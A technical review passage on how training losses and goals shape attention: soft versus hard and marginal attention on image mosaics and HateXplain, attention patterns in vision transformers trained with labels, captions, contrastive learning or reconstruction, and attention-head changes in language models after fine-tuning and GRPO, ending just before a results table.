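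In their experiments, the soft loss eventually reached zero for moderately large α, while the other two losses levelled off above zero for every α below 1. Under soft attention, each blend contains part of the true segment, which a good enough classifier can learn to recognise. Under the other losses, the classifier also has to label irrelevant segments on their own. A photograph of a frog may come from a car mosaic or a bird mosaic, so the classifier can do no better than give each of the three classes a probability of one third.

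A classifier that recognises every true segment perfectly and guesses evenly on the rest therefore achieves the lowest possible hard loss, (1 − α) ln 3, and the lowest possible marginal loss, −ln(α + (1 − α)/3). At α = 0.8, these are 0.22 and 0.14. Raising α from this point would still reduce the hard loss at a rate of 1.10 and the marginal loss at a rate of 0.77, but a soft classifier that identifies every blend would gain almost nothing from it.

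The researchers measured this incentive by raising α by 0.01, keeping the classifier fixed, and recording how much the loss fell. For soft attention, the incentive shrank as α grew and became negligible near α = 1. For the marginal loss, it shrank much less. For hard attention, it grew with α, but stayed close to zero for a long time at small values of α.

Hard attention starts slowly because the classifier learns from each segment in proportion to its weight. With five equal weights, four fifths of its training signal comes from irrelevant segments. The marginal loss avoids much of this by using the label to reassign credit. The classifier learns from segment j in proportion to

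γⱼ = aⱼp(xⱼ) / Σₖ aₖp(xₖ)

which is the probability that segment j was the source once the label is known. In the two-segment example, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25. As soon as the classifier does slightly better on the true segments, it learns more from them.

This explains the pattern in the mosaics fairly well. Under soft attention, training no longer pushes the weights to sharpen once the blend is good enough. Under hard attention, a segment with more weight than the others tends to keep its lead, but training makes no progress on mosaics in which the true segment never gains much weight.

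### The same destination at different speeds

Vashisht and Ramaswamy solved for the whole course of training in one very simple setting. Every true segment of a given class is the same vector, and the vectors for the C classes are at right angles to one another. The irrelevant segments average to zero and are at right angles to all the class vectors. Both networks are linear and start at zero. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

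The parameters then move in the same directions under all three losses, and only two numbers differ: the strength μ of the classifier and the strength ν of the focus model. The weight on the true segment is α = e^ν / (e^ν + m − 1). With the marginal equation rearranged to match the others, the focus model grows at these rates:

soft: dν/dt = α(1 − α) · μ(C − 1) / (C(e^(αμ) + C − 1))

hard: dν/dt = α(1 − α) · ln(Cβ) / C

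marginal: dν/dt = α(1 − α) · (β − 1/C) / (CZ)

Here β is the probability the classifier gives the true class when it sees the true segment alone, and Z = αβ + (1 − α)/C is the average probability over the segments. At the start of training, the three rates agree to first order, so they differ only after the classifier has learned something. As the classifier improves, μ grows and β approaches 1. The fraction in the soft equation then goes to zero, while the fractions in the other two equations approach positive constants.

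All three losses lead to perfect focus here, but at very different speeds. The equations imply that, late in training, the total weight on irrelevant segments shrinks in proportion to 1/t under the hard and marginal losses, but only to 1/(ln t)² under soft attention. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, that weight would fall about a thousandfold under the hard and marginal losses and about fourfold under soft attention. In the researchers' simulations, the marginal loss converged fastest, and hard attention ended with the largest ν.

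So even if two losses would eventually produce the same attention map, the maps people see can differ because training stops long before that point. But this conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Real segments of one class vary, and networks with several layers may have other ways to fit the data.

### Soft attention first, hard attention afterwards

Since soft attention makes good progress early and hard attention later, Vashisht and Ramaswamy tried a hybrid that trains with the soft loss and then switches to the hard one. They tested it on more mosaics and on HateXplain, a set of texts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. People had marked the words in these texts that justified the label, and the focus score here is the total weight on those words. Each cell gives the joint score and then the accuracy, in per cent.

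| Data | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | 37.1 / 75.3 | 37.8 / 63.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | 23.8 / 65.2 | 1.9 / 42.1 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | 79.2 / 83.2 | 13.6 / 46.6 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | 67.0 / 72.2 | 1.7 / 8.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |
| HateXplain, separate words | 4.6 / 51.6 | 2.7 / 54.3 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
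| HateXplain, words in context | 9.2 / 49.6 | 23.4 / 49.8 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |

On the five-segment CIFAR-10 mosaics, the switch closed most of the gap between the soft and marginal losses and changed accuracy by only 1.3 points. The order in which two losses are used in training can therefore matter, as well as the choice of losses. Training with hard attention from the start gave much worse results on every mosaic task except the first, where it matched soft attention's joint score.

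The marginal loss has no such advantage on CIFAR-100, which has many more classes. Soft attention had higher accuracy there and a slightly higher joint score. Blends may be harder to tell apart when there are many classes, in which case sharper focus would keep reducing the soft loss for longer. The paper does not test this. On HateXplain, the ranking of the losses changed when the researchers added a self-attention layer, which lets each word's vector draw on the others. They also trained image-captioning models, using a relaxed threshold of 0.3. The hybrid's joint score was 24.2%, against 23.2% for soft attention and 11.1% for hard attention.

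The conclusion that the marginal loss gives better attention maps is therefore too broad. HateXplain also provides a weaker standard of correctness than the mosaics, because people chose the marked words and a classifier may predict the label from other words correlated with it.

### Right answers from the wrong segment

Perfect accuracy does not guarantee correct focus. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) trained soft-attention models on 200 artificial mosaics, each made of nine segments, with two numbers describing each segment. In one three-class example, the model classified every mosaic correctly but gave the true segment the highest weight in only about 67% of them. Linear networks could achieve both perfect accuracy and perfect focus on this task, but ordinary training did not produce one that did.

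The model had learned to rank two of the classes above the irrelevant segments and the third class below them. When a mosaic contained the third class, attention went to irrelevant segments, and the resulting blend differed from those of the other two classes. The classifier could therefore identify the third class by the absence of the other two. In the attention map, an irrelevant segment would appear to be the reason for the label.

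Pandey and colleagues found two other ways the same kind of failure can happen. In one, no linear focus model could separate the true segments from the rest, but a wrong focus model and a matching classifier still produced the right labels. In the other, a two-layer classifier learned to separate the blends while the focus model still gave the segments nearly equal weights.

Changing the loss might not prevent the error with the low-ranked class. A classifier could label every irrelevant segment as that class while the focus model selects the true segment only for the other classes. The probability of the correct label can then approach 1 for every segment that receives weight, so the hard and marginal losses also approach zero. The fixed-focus analysis does not cover this case because it gives the true segment the same weight in every class.

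At most one class can be hidden in this way, so the problem should shrink as the number of classes grows. This may partly explain why joint scores came close to accuracy for soft attention on CIFAR-100 but not on the three-class CIFAR-10 task, though those experiments also differed in architecture and amount of training data.

### Variational attention in translation and question answering

Mosaics have one relevant segment by design. Translation and questions about images are less tidy, and here Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, had already compared the same three losses with a fourth. Variational attention adds a second network, used only in training, which sees the correct output and proposes a distribution q over the input positions. The loss is

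L_variational = −Σⱼ qⱼ ln p(xⱼ) + KL[q‖a]

The Kullback-Leibler term pulls q and the model's weights a towards each other. Setting q equal to a makes this term zero and leaves the hard loss. The best choice of q is the distribution γ from above, which makes the variational loss equal to the marginal loss. In the two-segment example with equal weights, q = (0.75, 0.25) gives a variational loss of 0.38 + 0.13 = 0.51, the same as the marginal loss, compared with 0.65 for the hard loss.

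Deng and colleagues used the same architecture and number of parameters for each loss, apart from the extra network used in training. The translation results are for German to English. Entropy measures how widely the attention spreads over the source words, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The last two columns show results for answering questions about images.

| Loss | Entropy | Perplexity | BLEU | Log loss on answers | Answer score |
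|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1.24 | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.76 | 58.93 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 7.37 | 31.40 | 1.78 | 57.60 |
| Marginal | 0.82 | 6.34 | 33.29 | 1.69 | 60.33 |
| Variational | 0.54 | 6.08 | 33.68 | 1.69 | 58.44 |

These versions add up all the possible choices during training. Variational attention still reached a BLEU score of 33.30 with a single sampled choice, which takes less computation. On a larger English-to-German task, it scored 24.98, compared with 24.10 for soft attention.

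If the entropies use natural logarithms, the soft model's attention was about as spread out as equal weights on 3.5 words. The equivalent was 2.3 words for the marginal loss, 1.7 for variational attention and barely more than one for hard attention. The hard model had by far the sharpest attention but the lowest BLEU score in the table, so sharper attention did not always go with better translation. For questions about images, variational attention had a better log loss than the soft model but a slightly lower answer score.

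The loss seems to have changed how widely attention was spread more than which words it focused on. In the sentences that Deng and colleagues plot, soft and variational attention mostly align the same words. In one, both align the English word "orientation" with a comma, because the German source has no direct equivalent. These are only a few examples, and the paper does not score the alignments against human ones, so it does not show which loss produced more accurate alignments.

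A variational model also produces two maps for the same word. The weights a use only the source sentence and the words translated so far. The distribution q uses the whole translation, and in the plotted examples it corrects some of the errors in a. The weights a are the better guide to how the model chose its next word, because q plays no part in that choice, but q may be better for aligning two finished sentences.

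Deng and colleagues also trained models under one interpretation of the weights and tested them under another. A model trained with soft attention performed almost as well when they classified its five most-attended positions separately and averaged the resulting probabilities. But models trained to choose a single position performed badly when given a weighted average of positions. The same weights can therefore be usable as probabilities but not as mixing coefficients.

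### Soft attention in recent models

The choice between blending first and classifying first also comes up in medical imaging, where a label often applies to a whole scan rather than to a part of it. *Weakly-supervised Kidney Tumor Classification from CT Scans with Multi-Instance Learning* (Ariva et al., 2026) compares the two designs and cites Raff and Holt's finding that many popular models that blend first let the final classifier use all the parts jointly, without constraint. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which studies models that score the steps of a solution, warns that attention pooling can lead to degenerate solutions. Both points fit the fixed-focus analysis, in which a classifier of blends could succeed without sharp attention.

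How well soft attention locates the relevant parts also depends on the data. *SGPMIL* (2025) compared attention scores with marked regions of microscope slides. It reports the AUC, the probability that a relevant patch scores higher than an irrelevant one (0.5 for random scores). A standard soft-attention model reached 0.910 on the CAMELYON16 slides but only 0.560 on another collection, BRACS.

For transformers, several papers interpret the weights of ordinary soft attention as probabilities. Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, treat them as probabilities of hidden connections between tokens, which makes a head's output the expectation of the value vectors. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) similarly introduces a hidden source position for each query. Any single head can be read this way, because its weights form a probability distribution and its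 output is an average.

The model's prediction is generally not an average over hidden choices, because later layers transform the blend nonlinearly. The prediction from an average vector therefore generally differs from the average of the predictions. In the two-segment example, these probabilities were 0.66 and 0.60. Deng and colleagues prove that the gap is small if the function from weights to predictions has little curvature, and it disappears if one position has all the weight. Neither condition holds automatically in a deep transformer.

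*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) claims that transformer attention is a provably optimal approximation to the distribution of the hidden source. But the best distribution in the variational loss depends on the correct output, as γ does, and a language model computes its weights before it has that output, the next token. So the weights could at most be optimal among distributions that don't depend on the next token.

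Training a transformer with the marginal loss instead would be difficult, because the number of joint choices multiplies with every attention query. Deng and colleagues note that the best translation models of 2018 made the equivalent of about 150 queries per translated word. The mosaic experiments avoided this problem by using a single attention step and one relevant segment, so their effect sizes may not carry over to models with many interacting heads.

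## Vision transformers trained for different goals

Vashisht and Ramaswamy's losses used the attention weights in different ways, but every model had to predict the same labels. Some image models learn to name the object in a photograph, some to match a photograph with its caption, and some to fill in hidden parts of a photograph. Attention in these three kinds of model is fairly similar in the early layers and very different in the later ones.

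### Six models and four goals

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One version, ViT-B/16, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It usually also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. With a class token, each head produces 197 attention distributions per image, one for that token and one for each patch.

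*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models trained with four kinds of goal. One is label prediction, in which the model names the category of a photograph. Another is caption matching, in which the model picks the correct caption for a photograph from among many. CLIP learns this way, using one network for images and another for text.

Contrastive learning needs no labels or captions. It trains a model to produce similar outputs for altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops with changed colours, and different outputs for other photographs. MoCo v3 works this way. DINO instead trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another crop of the same photograph. It doesn't compare different photographs, but Walmer and colleagues count it as contrastive because the two methods are so similar. Reconstruction trains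 a model to predict hidden patches of an image. MAE predicts the missing pixels, and BEiT predicts a code for each missing patch.

| Model | Goal | Training images | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labels | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | Strongly altered and blended images |
| CLIP | Captions | 400 million image-text pairs | Random crops only, batches of 32,768 |
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | ImageNet-1k | Two crops per image, batches of 4,096 |
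| DINO | Contrastive | ImageNet-1k | Many crops per image, batches of 1,024 |
| MAE | Reconstruction | ImageNet-1k | 75% of patches hidden, batches of 4,096 |
| BEiT | Reconstruction | ImageNet-1k | About 40% of patches hidden, batches of 2,048 |

### Where the late layers attend

Walmer and colleagues ran all six models on the same 5,000 photographs, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet categories, and averaged the class token's attention map for every head.

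In the late layers of DINO and MoCo, the average attention maps were blobs in the centre, because these heads tend to attend to a photograph's main object, which is usually in the middle. The heads of MAE and BEiT differed more from one another, probably because a model that has to reconstruct every region needs information from all over the image.

The supervised model and CLIP attended to a few scattered patches with no apparent connection to the object. Many heads and layers attended to the same patches in a given photograph, but the patches changed from one photograph to the next. Walmer and colleagues call these attention maps sparse repeating patterns. They suggest that scene analysis is complete by this stage and that these layers contribute to the final decision, since the internal vectors kept getting better at separating image categories in the same layers.

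Walmer and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each one's class-token vector with those of labelled photographs and using the 20 nearest. Accuracy was 75.75% with CLIP's vectors and 76.06% with DINO's. However, DINO's late attention maps usually show the object, while CLIP's usually show a scatter of patches. Two models can therefore encode an image's category about equally well even if only one has attention maps that look like an explanation of the classification.

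### How far attention reaches

To compare heads by number, Walmer and colleagues used the average attention distance:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ d(i, j)

where N is the number of patches, αᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and d(i, j) is the distance between them when the whole grid measures 1 by 1. A head in which every patch attends only to itself has a distance of 0. If every patch attends to its right-hand neighbour, the distance is about 0.07, and with equal weights on all patches it is about 0.52.

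Walmer and colleagues plotted the attention distances of heads in each layer of six models. All six had many long-range heads in the first layers and shorter distances around layers 3 to 6, but they differed after that. In the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, distances rose again until the last layers had only long-range heads. In MAE and BEiT, the average distance stayed lower, and the later layers kept a mix of short-range and long-range heads.

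The late heads of CLIP and DINO are all long-range, but CLIP's attend to scattered patches and DINO's attend to the object. Attention distance does not capture this difference because it measures only how far attention reaches.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, found the same difference in attention distance between MoCo v3 and SimMIM, a reconstruction method similar to MAE. Both models were ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. MoCo's attention reached much further, especially in the later layers. Park and colleagues also plotted the attention maps of two patches in different parts of a photograph. MoCo's two maps were almost identical, both tracing the outline of the object, while SimMIM's maps depended on the patch.

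### Whether each patch has its own map

Park and colleagues measured this with normalized mutual information. Suppose that someone picks one of the N patches at random as the query q, and then picks a second patch k with the probabilities given by the attention weights of q. The measure is

NMI = I(q; k) / √(H(q) H(k))

where I(q; k) is the mutual information, the amount that knowing q reveals about k. H(q) and H(k) are the entropies of the two choices, which measure how unpredictable each is on its own. If every patch attends to the same places, knowing q doesn't help to predict k, so the mutual information is zero. It is 1 if every patch attends only to itself.

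A made-up example with a row of four patches shows how this differs from attention distance, measured here in patches. In the first three cases, each patch gives a weight of 0.7 to one patch and 0.1 to each of the other three.

| Who gets the weight of 0.7 | Distance | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| The patch itself | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| The patch two places away | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| The second patch, for every query | 1.1 | 0 |
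| Nobody (equal weights) | 1.25 | 0 |

Long-range attention can still be specific to each patch, as in the second row. The last two rows have the same low NMI, but only one has a clear focus, so determining whether a low-NMI head focuses on an object requires looking at its attention maps.

In the later layers, MoCo's NMI was much lower than SimMIM's. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, with DINO and a variant of MoCo scoring lower than BEiT and MAE. The difference between MoCo and SimMIM also held at three model sizes.

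The losses may explain this. A contrastive loss compares descriptions of whole images, so the model gains little from giving each patch its own information. A reconstruction loss trains the model to predict the content of particular patches, and the best clues are often in nearby patches. Theorists have since proved, for simplified settings, that the two objectives lead to different attention patterns.

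However, part of the result for the last layer may be a by-product of a loss that reads only the class token. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out in *The Explainability Illusion* that such a loss does not constrain the last layer's outputs for the patches. Training then adjusts that layer's parameters only to improve the class token's output, and the patches' attention maps result from those parameters. This cannot explain the low values in earlier layers, because their outputs for the patches still feed into the class token.

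Whether a model's last layer looks local or object-centred also depends on which token's attention is plotted. In *Learning with Unmasked Tokens Drives Stronger Vision Learners*, Kim, Chun and colleagues (2023) found that individual patches in MAE's last layer attended mostly to their surroundings, whether they lay on the animal or in the background. But Walmer and colleagues found that MAE's class token tended to attend to the object, even though MAE's loss includes no task specifically for that token.

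### What stayed the same

Every model Walmer and colleagues examined had offset local heads, in which each patch attends to a position a fixed distance and direction away, such as the patch directly above it. To find these heads, the researchers centred each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged the maps over all patches and 5,000 photographs. A head that attends to the patch above produces a bright spot just above the centre of the averaged map.

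Such heads are useful because a vision transformer has no built-in way to detect how two features are arranged. A head that attends evenly to its surroundings can detect that an eye is near a beak, but not which is on the left. A convolutional network can detect the arrangement directly because its filters have separate parameters for each relative position.

The offset heads appeared in all six main models and in all 20 models of a wider set, which ranged in size from small to huge and used patches of 8 to 32 pixels. Some of the larger models also had diagonal offsets. The heads were mostly in the first three to six layers in models trained with labels, captions or contrastive learning, but also occurred deeper in MAE and BEiT. Previous-token heads in language models, which form under every seed Trott examined, do much the same thing in one dimension.

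Walmer and colleagues conclude that vision transformers need offset heads. Finding them in 20 models is good evidence that training regularly produces them, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Testing that would require preventing these heads from forming and measuring whether accuracy drops.

Vision transformers learn these local patterns during training. *ConViT* (2021) compares the attention maps of DeiT, a vision transformer trained with labels, before and after training. The maps look essentially random before training. Afterwards, most heads in the first layer attend to a patch and its immediate surroundings, and those in the tenth layer attend to patches across the image.

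The other common feature is that attention separates the object from the background early on. For each head, Walmer and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the class token's attention and compared them with the true outline of the object. They measured the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. If an object covers 40 patches and the attended region covers 50, with 30 in common, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5.

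The best head's IoU levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. It then fell sharply in the supervised model and CLIP, where the sparse patterns began, but generally fell less in the self-supervised models, which were trained without labels or captions. A supervised model's middle layers might therefore show the object in their attention maps even when its last layers show only scattered patches.

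These scores need a baseline, because a head can overlap with an object without detecting it. Equal weights on all patches would give an IoU of about 0.25 for an object that fills 30% of the image. A head that always attended to the centre would usually do better, because that is where the objects are, and choosing the best of 12 heads raises the score further. Walmer and colleagues infer that the models already distinguish foreground from background well by the middle layers. This is plausible, and the maps of single photographs support it for some heads, but comparing the heads with a fixed central blob would give stronger evidence.

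### How much is due to the goal

The six models differ in their training data and settings as well as their goals. The supervised model learned from labeled ImageNet photographs and CLIP from 400 million captioned images. Image augmentations and batch sizes also varied, among other settings, so we cannot attribute the whole difference between CLIP and DINO to their goals.

The comparison between contrastive learning and reconstruction is more reliable, because MoCo, DINO, MAE and BEiT were all trained on ImageNet-1k. But the methods presented the images differently. During training, MAE's encoder, the part that researchers keep afterward, receives only 49 of the 196 patches in each image. It receives all 196 when researchers draw its attention maps.

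Attention also depends on the networks around the encoder. MAE reconstructs the image in a separate decoder, which its developers discard after training. BEiT has no such decoder, and SimMIM has only a shallow output layer, so their last encoder layers have to do some of the reconstruction. Park and colleagues found that NMI in the late layers was lower in MAE's encoder than in SimMIM, and higher in MAE's decoder. The late attention maps of MAE and SimMIM therefore differ partly because of where reconstruction happens, even though the two models have nearly the same goal.

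Size is a less likely explanation. Walmer and colleagues found that the attention distances followed the same course within each type of training in all 20 models, despite the differences in size and patch size. Park and colleagues provide further evidence for the role of the loss by combining the two goals:

L = (1 − λ) L_reconstruction + λ L_contrastive

With λ at 0.2, NMI remained high in the early layers, as in SimMIM, and fell in the later layers, as in MoCo. Each loss seems to have most influenced the layers it normally relies on. Some hybrids also beat both original methods on ImageNet classification, whether Park and colleagues retrained the whole network for the task or only added a linear classifier.

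Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, isolated the effect of the loss more carefully. They trained a larger model, ViT-L/16, from scratch on ImageNet-1k with DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also uses masked patches. They then repeated the training with one or both of two new terms in the loss. The first term uses a random box drawn on the image. One copy of the network, the teacher, receives only the part inside the box. The other copy, the student, receives the whole image but can use only the last-layer heads that attend most to the box, and it must match the teacher's output. The second term does the same for everything outside the box. Whether used alone or together, the new terms replaced a tenth of one part of the original loss.

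To test the maps, Nozawa and colleagues averaged the class token's attention over the 16 heads of the last layer and marked every patch with above-average attention as foreground. The last two columns show the mean IoU in per cent on two sets of images.

| Loss | Average maps of the heads | ImageNet-Segmentation | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Mostly central | 63.67 | 58.10 |
| With inside term | Different regions for different heads | 63.93 | 57.82 |
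| With outside term | Some central, some avoiding the centre | 63.65 | 58.23 |
| With both terms | A mixture, some of them broader | 67.29 | 60.68 |

The data and the architecture stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a small change to the loss can reorganize the heads. The figures don't include the spread over random seeds, so the differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Either term alone changed the heads' maps a good deal but hardly changed the IoU. The test averages the heads' maps before comparing them with the object, so it doesn't show which parts of the image each head attends to.

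These terms select heads by their attention, so the experiment is more like adding attention terms for text classifiers than like training on captions instead of labels. Classification performance also fell slightly.

Kim and colleagues added a term to MAE's loss for a similar purpose. The term makes the encoder's description of the visible patches match a description of the complete image, which they hoped would widen the encoder's attention. ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning rose by 0.6 points to 84.2%. But they also changed how they cropped and altered the images, so their model and the original MAE differ in more than the loss.

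*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a useful control for such experiments. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a ViT-B/16 with maps of where people had looked in each image, and another with the same maps assigned to the wrong images. Any effect of merely training on human gaze maps should appear in both copies, so a difference between them would have to come from the match between map and image, or from chance variation between the runs.

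### Register tokens

Attention in later models divides less neatly by training goal. Nozawa and colleagues averaged the attention maps of four publicly available models over the ImageNet validation images. Artifacts, which are isolated patches with very high attention, appeared in DeiT III, which was trained with labels, in CLIP, which was trained with captions, and in DINOv2, which was trained with neither. The maps were clearer in a version of DINOv2 with register tokens.

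Registers are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Darcet and colleagues, who introduced them to vision transformers, found that models without registers reuse some background patches to store information about the whole image. These patches resemble the attention sinks of language models in that they draw attention for reasons that have little to do with the content at their position. Registers give the model another place to store this information.

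Walmer and colleagues' sparse repeating patterns are probably at least partly the same phenomenon. Both occur in CLIP and in models trained with labels, and both involve strong attention to seemingly arbitrary patches. If so, the patterns do not show that a model learned from labels or captions, since DINOv2 can also produce them. Adding registers, which changes the architecture but not the training goal, largely removes them.

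Walmer and colleagues also studied models with patches of 32 pixels instead of 16. In these models, the sparse patterns were weaker, and CLIP's late maps were mostly central blobs like those of DINO and MoCo. The researchers suggested that the sparse patterns might indicate overfitting. Registers are another possible explanation, because an image with only 49 patches has fewer background patches that could serve as registers, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

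A clean attention map can still be incomplete, because registers receive attention like any other token but don't appear in a map of the image. If a class token gave 0.4 of its weight to registers, a map of the patches would account for only the other 0.6. Registers also don't prevent every artifact. All of Nozawa and colleagues' retrained models had registers, but the one with only the outside term still attended strongly to a single patch in the top-left corner.

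### Seeds and patch-level explanations

Walmer and colleagues used released models, with one training run for each combination of method and architecture, and so did Park and colleagues for most of their comparisons. Neither study measured how much changing only the seed would alter the attention. The models of other sizes provide some indirect evidence, since each was trained separately from its own initial values. The broad trends in attention distance and NMI held across these models, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one seed, but this is much weaker evidence about individual heads.

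Schaffer and colleagues trained vision transformers with several seeds and found that the models' explanations could reverse. However, they studied the internal vectors of the patches, not the attention weights. They applied each model's final classifier, which normally reads the class token, to each patch and recorded its score for the correct category. They called a model aligned if the patches on the object scored higher on average than the background in at least two thirds of the images, inverted if this happened in fewer than one third, and unexplainable otherwise.

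For most of the released classifiers, this method gave the expected result. In one ViT-B/16 trained with labels, the object scored higher in 98.7% of images. The figure was 2.0% for the CLIP model of the same size, where the score is a patch's similarity to a caption naming the object. It was 6.4% for another ViT-B/16 classifier that was just as accurate as the first. Its developers had trained it with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. The optimizer may matter as much as the goal here, although the two classifiers' training could also differ in other ways.

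The results with registers were inconclusive. The largest DINOv2 model's score rose from 75.6% to 96.8% with registers, but the next largest model's score fell from 63.5% to 41.1%.

For the seed experiments, Schaffer and colleagues built artificial 20-by-20-pixel images, each with a small object placed at random in background noise. They trained small 12-layer vision transformers on many versions of tasks using these images, with three seeds for each version. In one version of a task that imitates caption matching, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Results also differed between seeds in some of the label-prediction tasks. These are selected examples, and across all the runs each kind of data tended to produce one outcome, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a seed reverses the result in practice.

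They also do not show whether the attention weights changed. A patch's score depends on the attention weights, the vectors that the heads pass on, the residual connections and the feed-forward layers. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a toy transformer with one attention layer can produce identical outputs with aligned or inverted patch scores. In their construction, the two cases differ in the sign of the value matrix, which is not used to compute that layer's attention weights. Reversed patch scores are therefore weak evidence that the attention weights differ.

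A direct test would be to train one of these vision transformers several times, changing only the seed, and compare attention distance, NMI and the best-matching heads across runs. Bali and colleagues' results for language models suggest that the share of long-range heads in a layer could be much the same in every run, while many individual heads in the middle layers could have no close counterpart in other runs.

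## Language models before and after further training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, for instance to make it better at mathematics. Attention is easier to compare before and after this training than between two separately trained models. The further-trained model starts from the original's parameters, so head 3 of layer 5 in one corresponds to head 3 of layer 5 in the other, whereas researchers must match heads between models trained from different seeds. They can also train several copies of one model in different ways, all starting from the same parameters.

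Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Distillation does the same with answers written by a stronger model, usually including its step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning provides no answers to copy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and a program checks which of them reach the right result. Answer i then receives the advantage

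Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where Rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If one answer in five is correct, its advantage is 1.79, and each wrong answer gets −0.45. If all five are correct, every advantage is zero, and the rewards provide nothing to learn from. None of these standard losses has a term for the attention weights.

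### Finding the heads that matter

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. They also studied a distilled model of the same size that the company DeepSeek had released. For each model, they traced the circuit that does most of the work on a task:

1. Take a competition problem and two ways of starting an answer. One is typical of the base model ("To solve this problem, we'll ..."), and the other is typical of a model trained to reason ("Okay, so I have this problem ...").
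2. Run the model on both versions and record what each component passes on.
3. Score every connection from a component u to a later component v. The score estimates how much the model's output would change if v received u's output from the other version.
4. Keep the 5,000 connections with the largest scores, then remove weak connections and isolated components.

The score in the third step is

score(u → v) = (z − z′) · g

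where z and z′ are the outputs of u for the two versions, and g is the gradient at the input of v, averaged over points between the two versions. A head counts as emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

Park and colleagues also built circuits after every 100 training steps. About half of the new heads in supervised fine-tuning had appeared by step 100, and most of them lasted to the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit throughout training, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. The researchers interpret this as a search that adds heads and keeps the useful ones.

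They report that the final GRPO heads overlap little with the mid-to-late-layer heads from supervised fine-tuning. This is hard to check because they list only five heads from each set. Two of those five appear under both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same dataset, and three appear under both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on GSM8K. The unlisted heads could overlap less.

The contrast between the methods also depends on the starting model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, supervised fine-tuning again added many heads, but GRPO also added many after step 500. They suggest that GRPO had to build broader skills because this model was weaker at mathematics. The original contrast may also be due to learning rates, since supervised fine-tuning used a rate 40 times as high as GRPO's on OpenR1-Math-220k. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO on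 Llama used an even lower rate and still added many heads.

### Important heads and changed attention

These circuits show which heads matter, but not where they attend. A head's output also depends on the value vectors, so it can change while the attention weights stay the same. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are 1 and 2, its output is 1.3. If further training changes the first value to 3, the output rises to 2.7, but the attention weights are unchanged. A head can also become more important because a later layer makes more use of its output.

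The choice of prompts creates another problem. For the base model, Park and colleagues treated the plain opening as the normal version and the reasoning-style opening as the corrupted one, but they swapped the two for the trained models. A head might therefore enter the circuit because of this swap rather than because training changed the head.

Their own results show that two circuits can differ considerably without any training between them. Qwen3-8B can run with or without a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. The parameters are the same either way, but the circuit contained many more heads when thinking was off.

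The cutoff in the fourth step can also exaggerate a small change or hide a large one. If the threshold is 0.1, a connection whose score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 may bring a new head into the circuit, while one that falls from 0.50 to 0.20 keeps its head in the circuit. Heads near the threshold could therefore enter or leave the circuit during GRPO even if their importance changed only slightly. Park and colleagues also calculated a graded measure of how much each head's importance changed, which broadly agreed with the circuits. But this measure uses the same connection scores, so it does not remove the effect of the prompts.

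It is therefore unclear whether the new heads contradict earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model to track entities in a text mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. Park and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to the task and the type of training. But a head whose importance rises past a cutoff could be described either as new or as an existing head that training strengthened.

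### Testing the new heads by removing them

To test whether the heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten heads to zero and measured accuracy on mathematics competitions. They compared the new "reasoning heads" with heads found only in the base model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. These are the results for two distilled models, in per cent:

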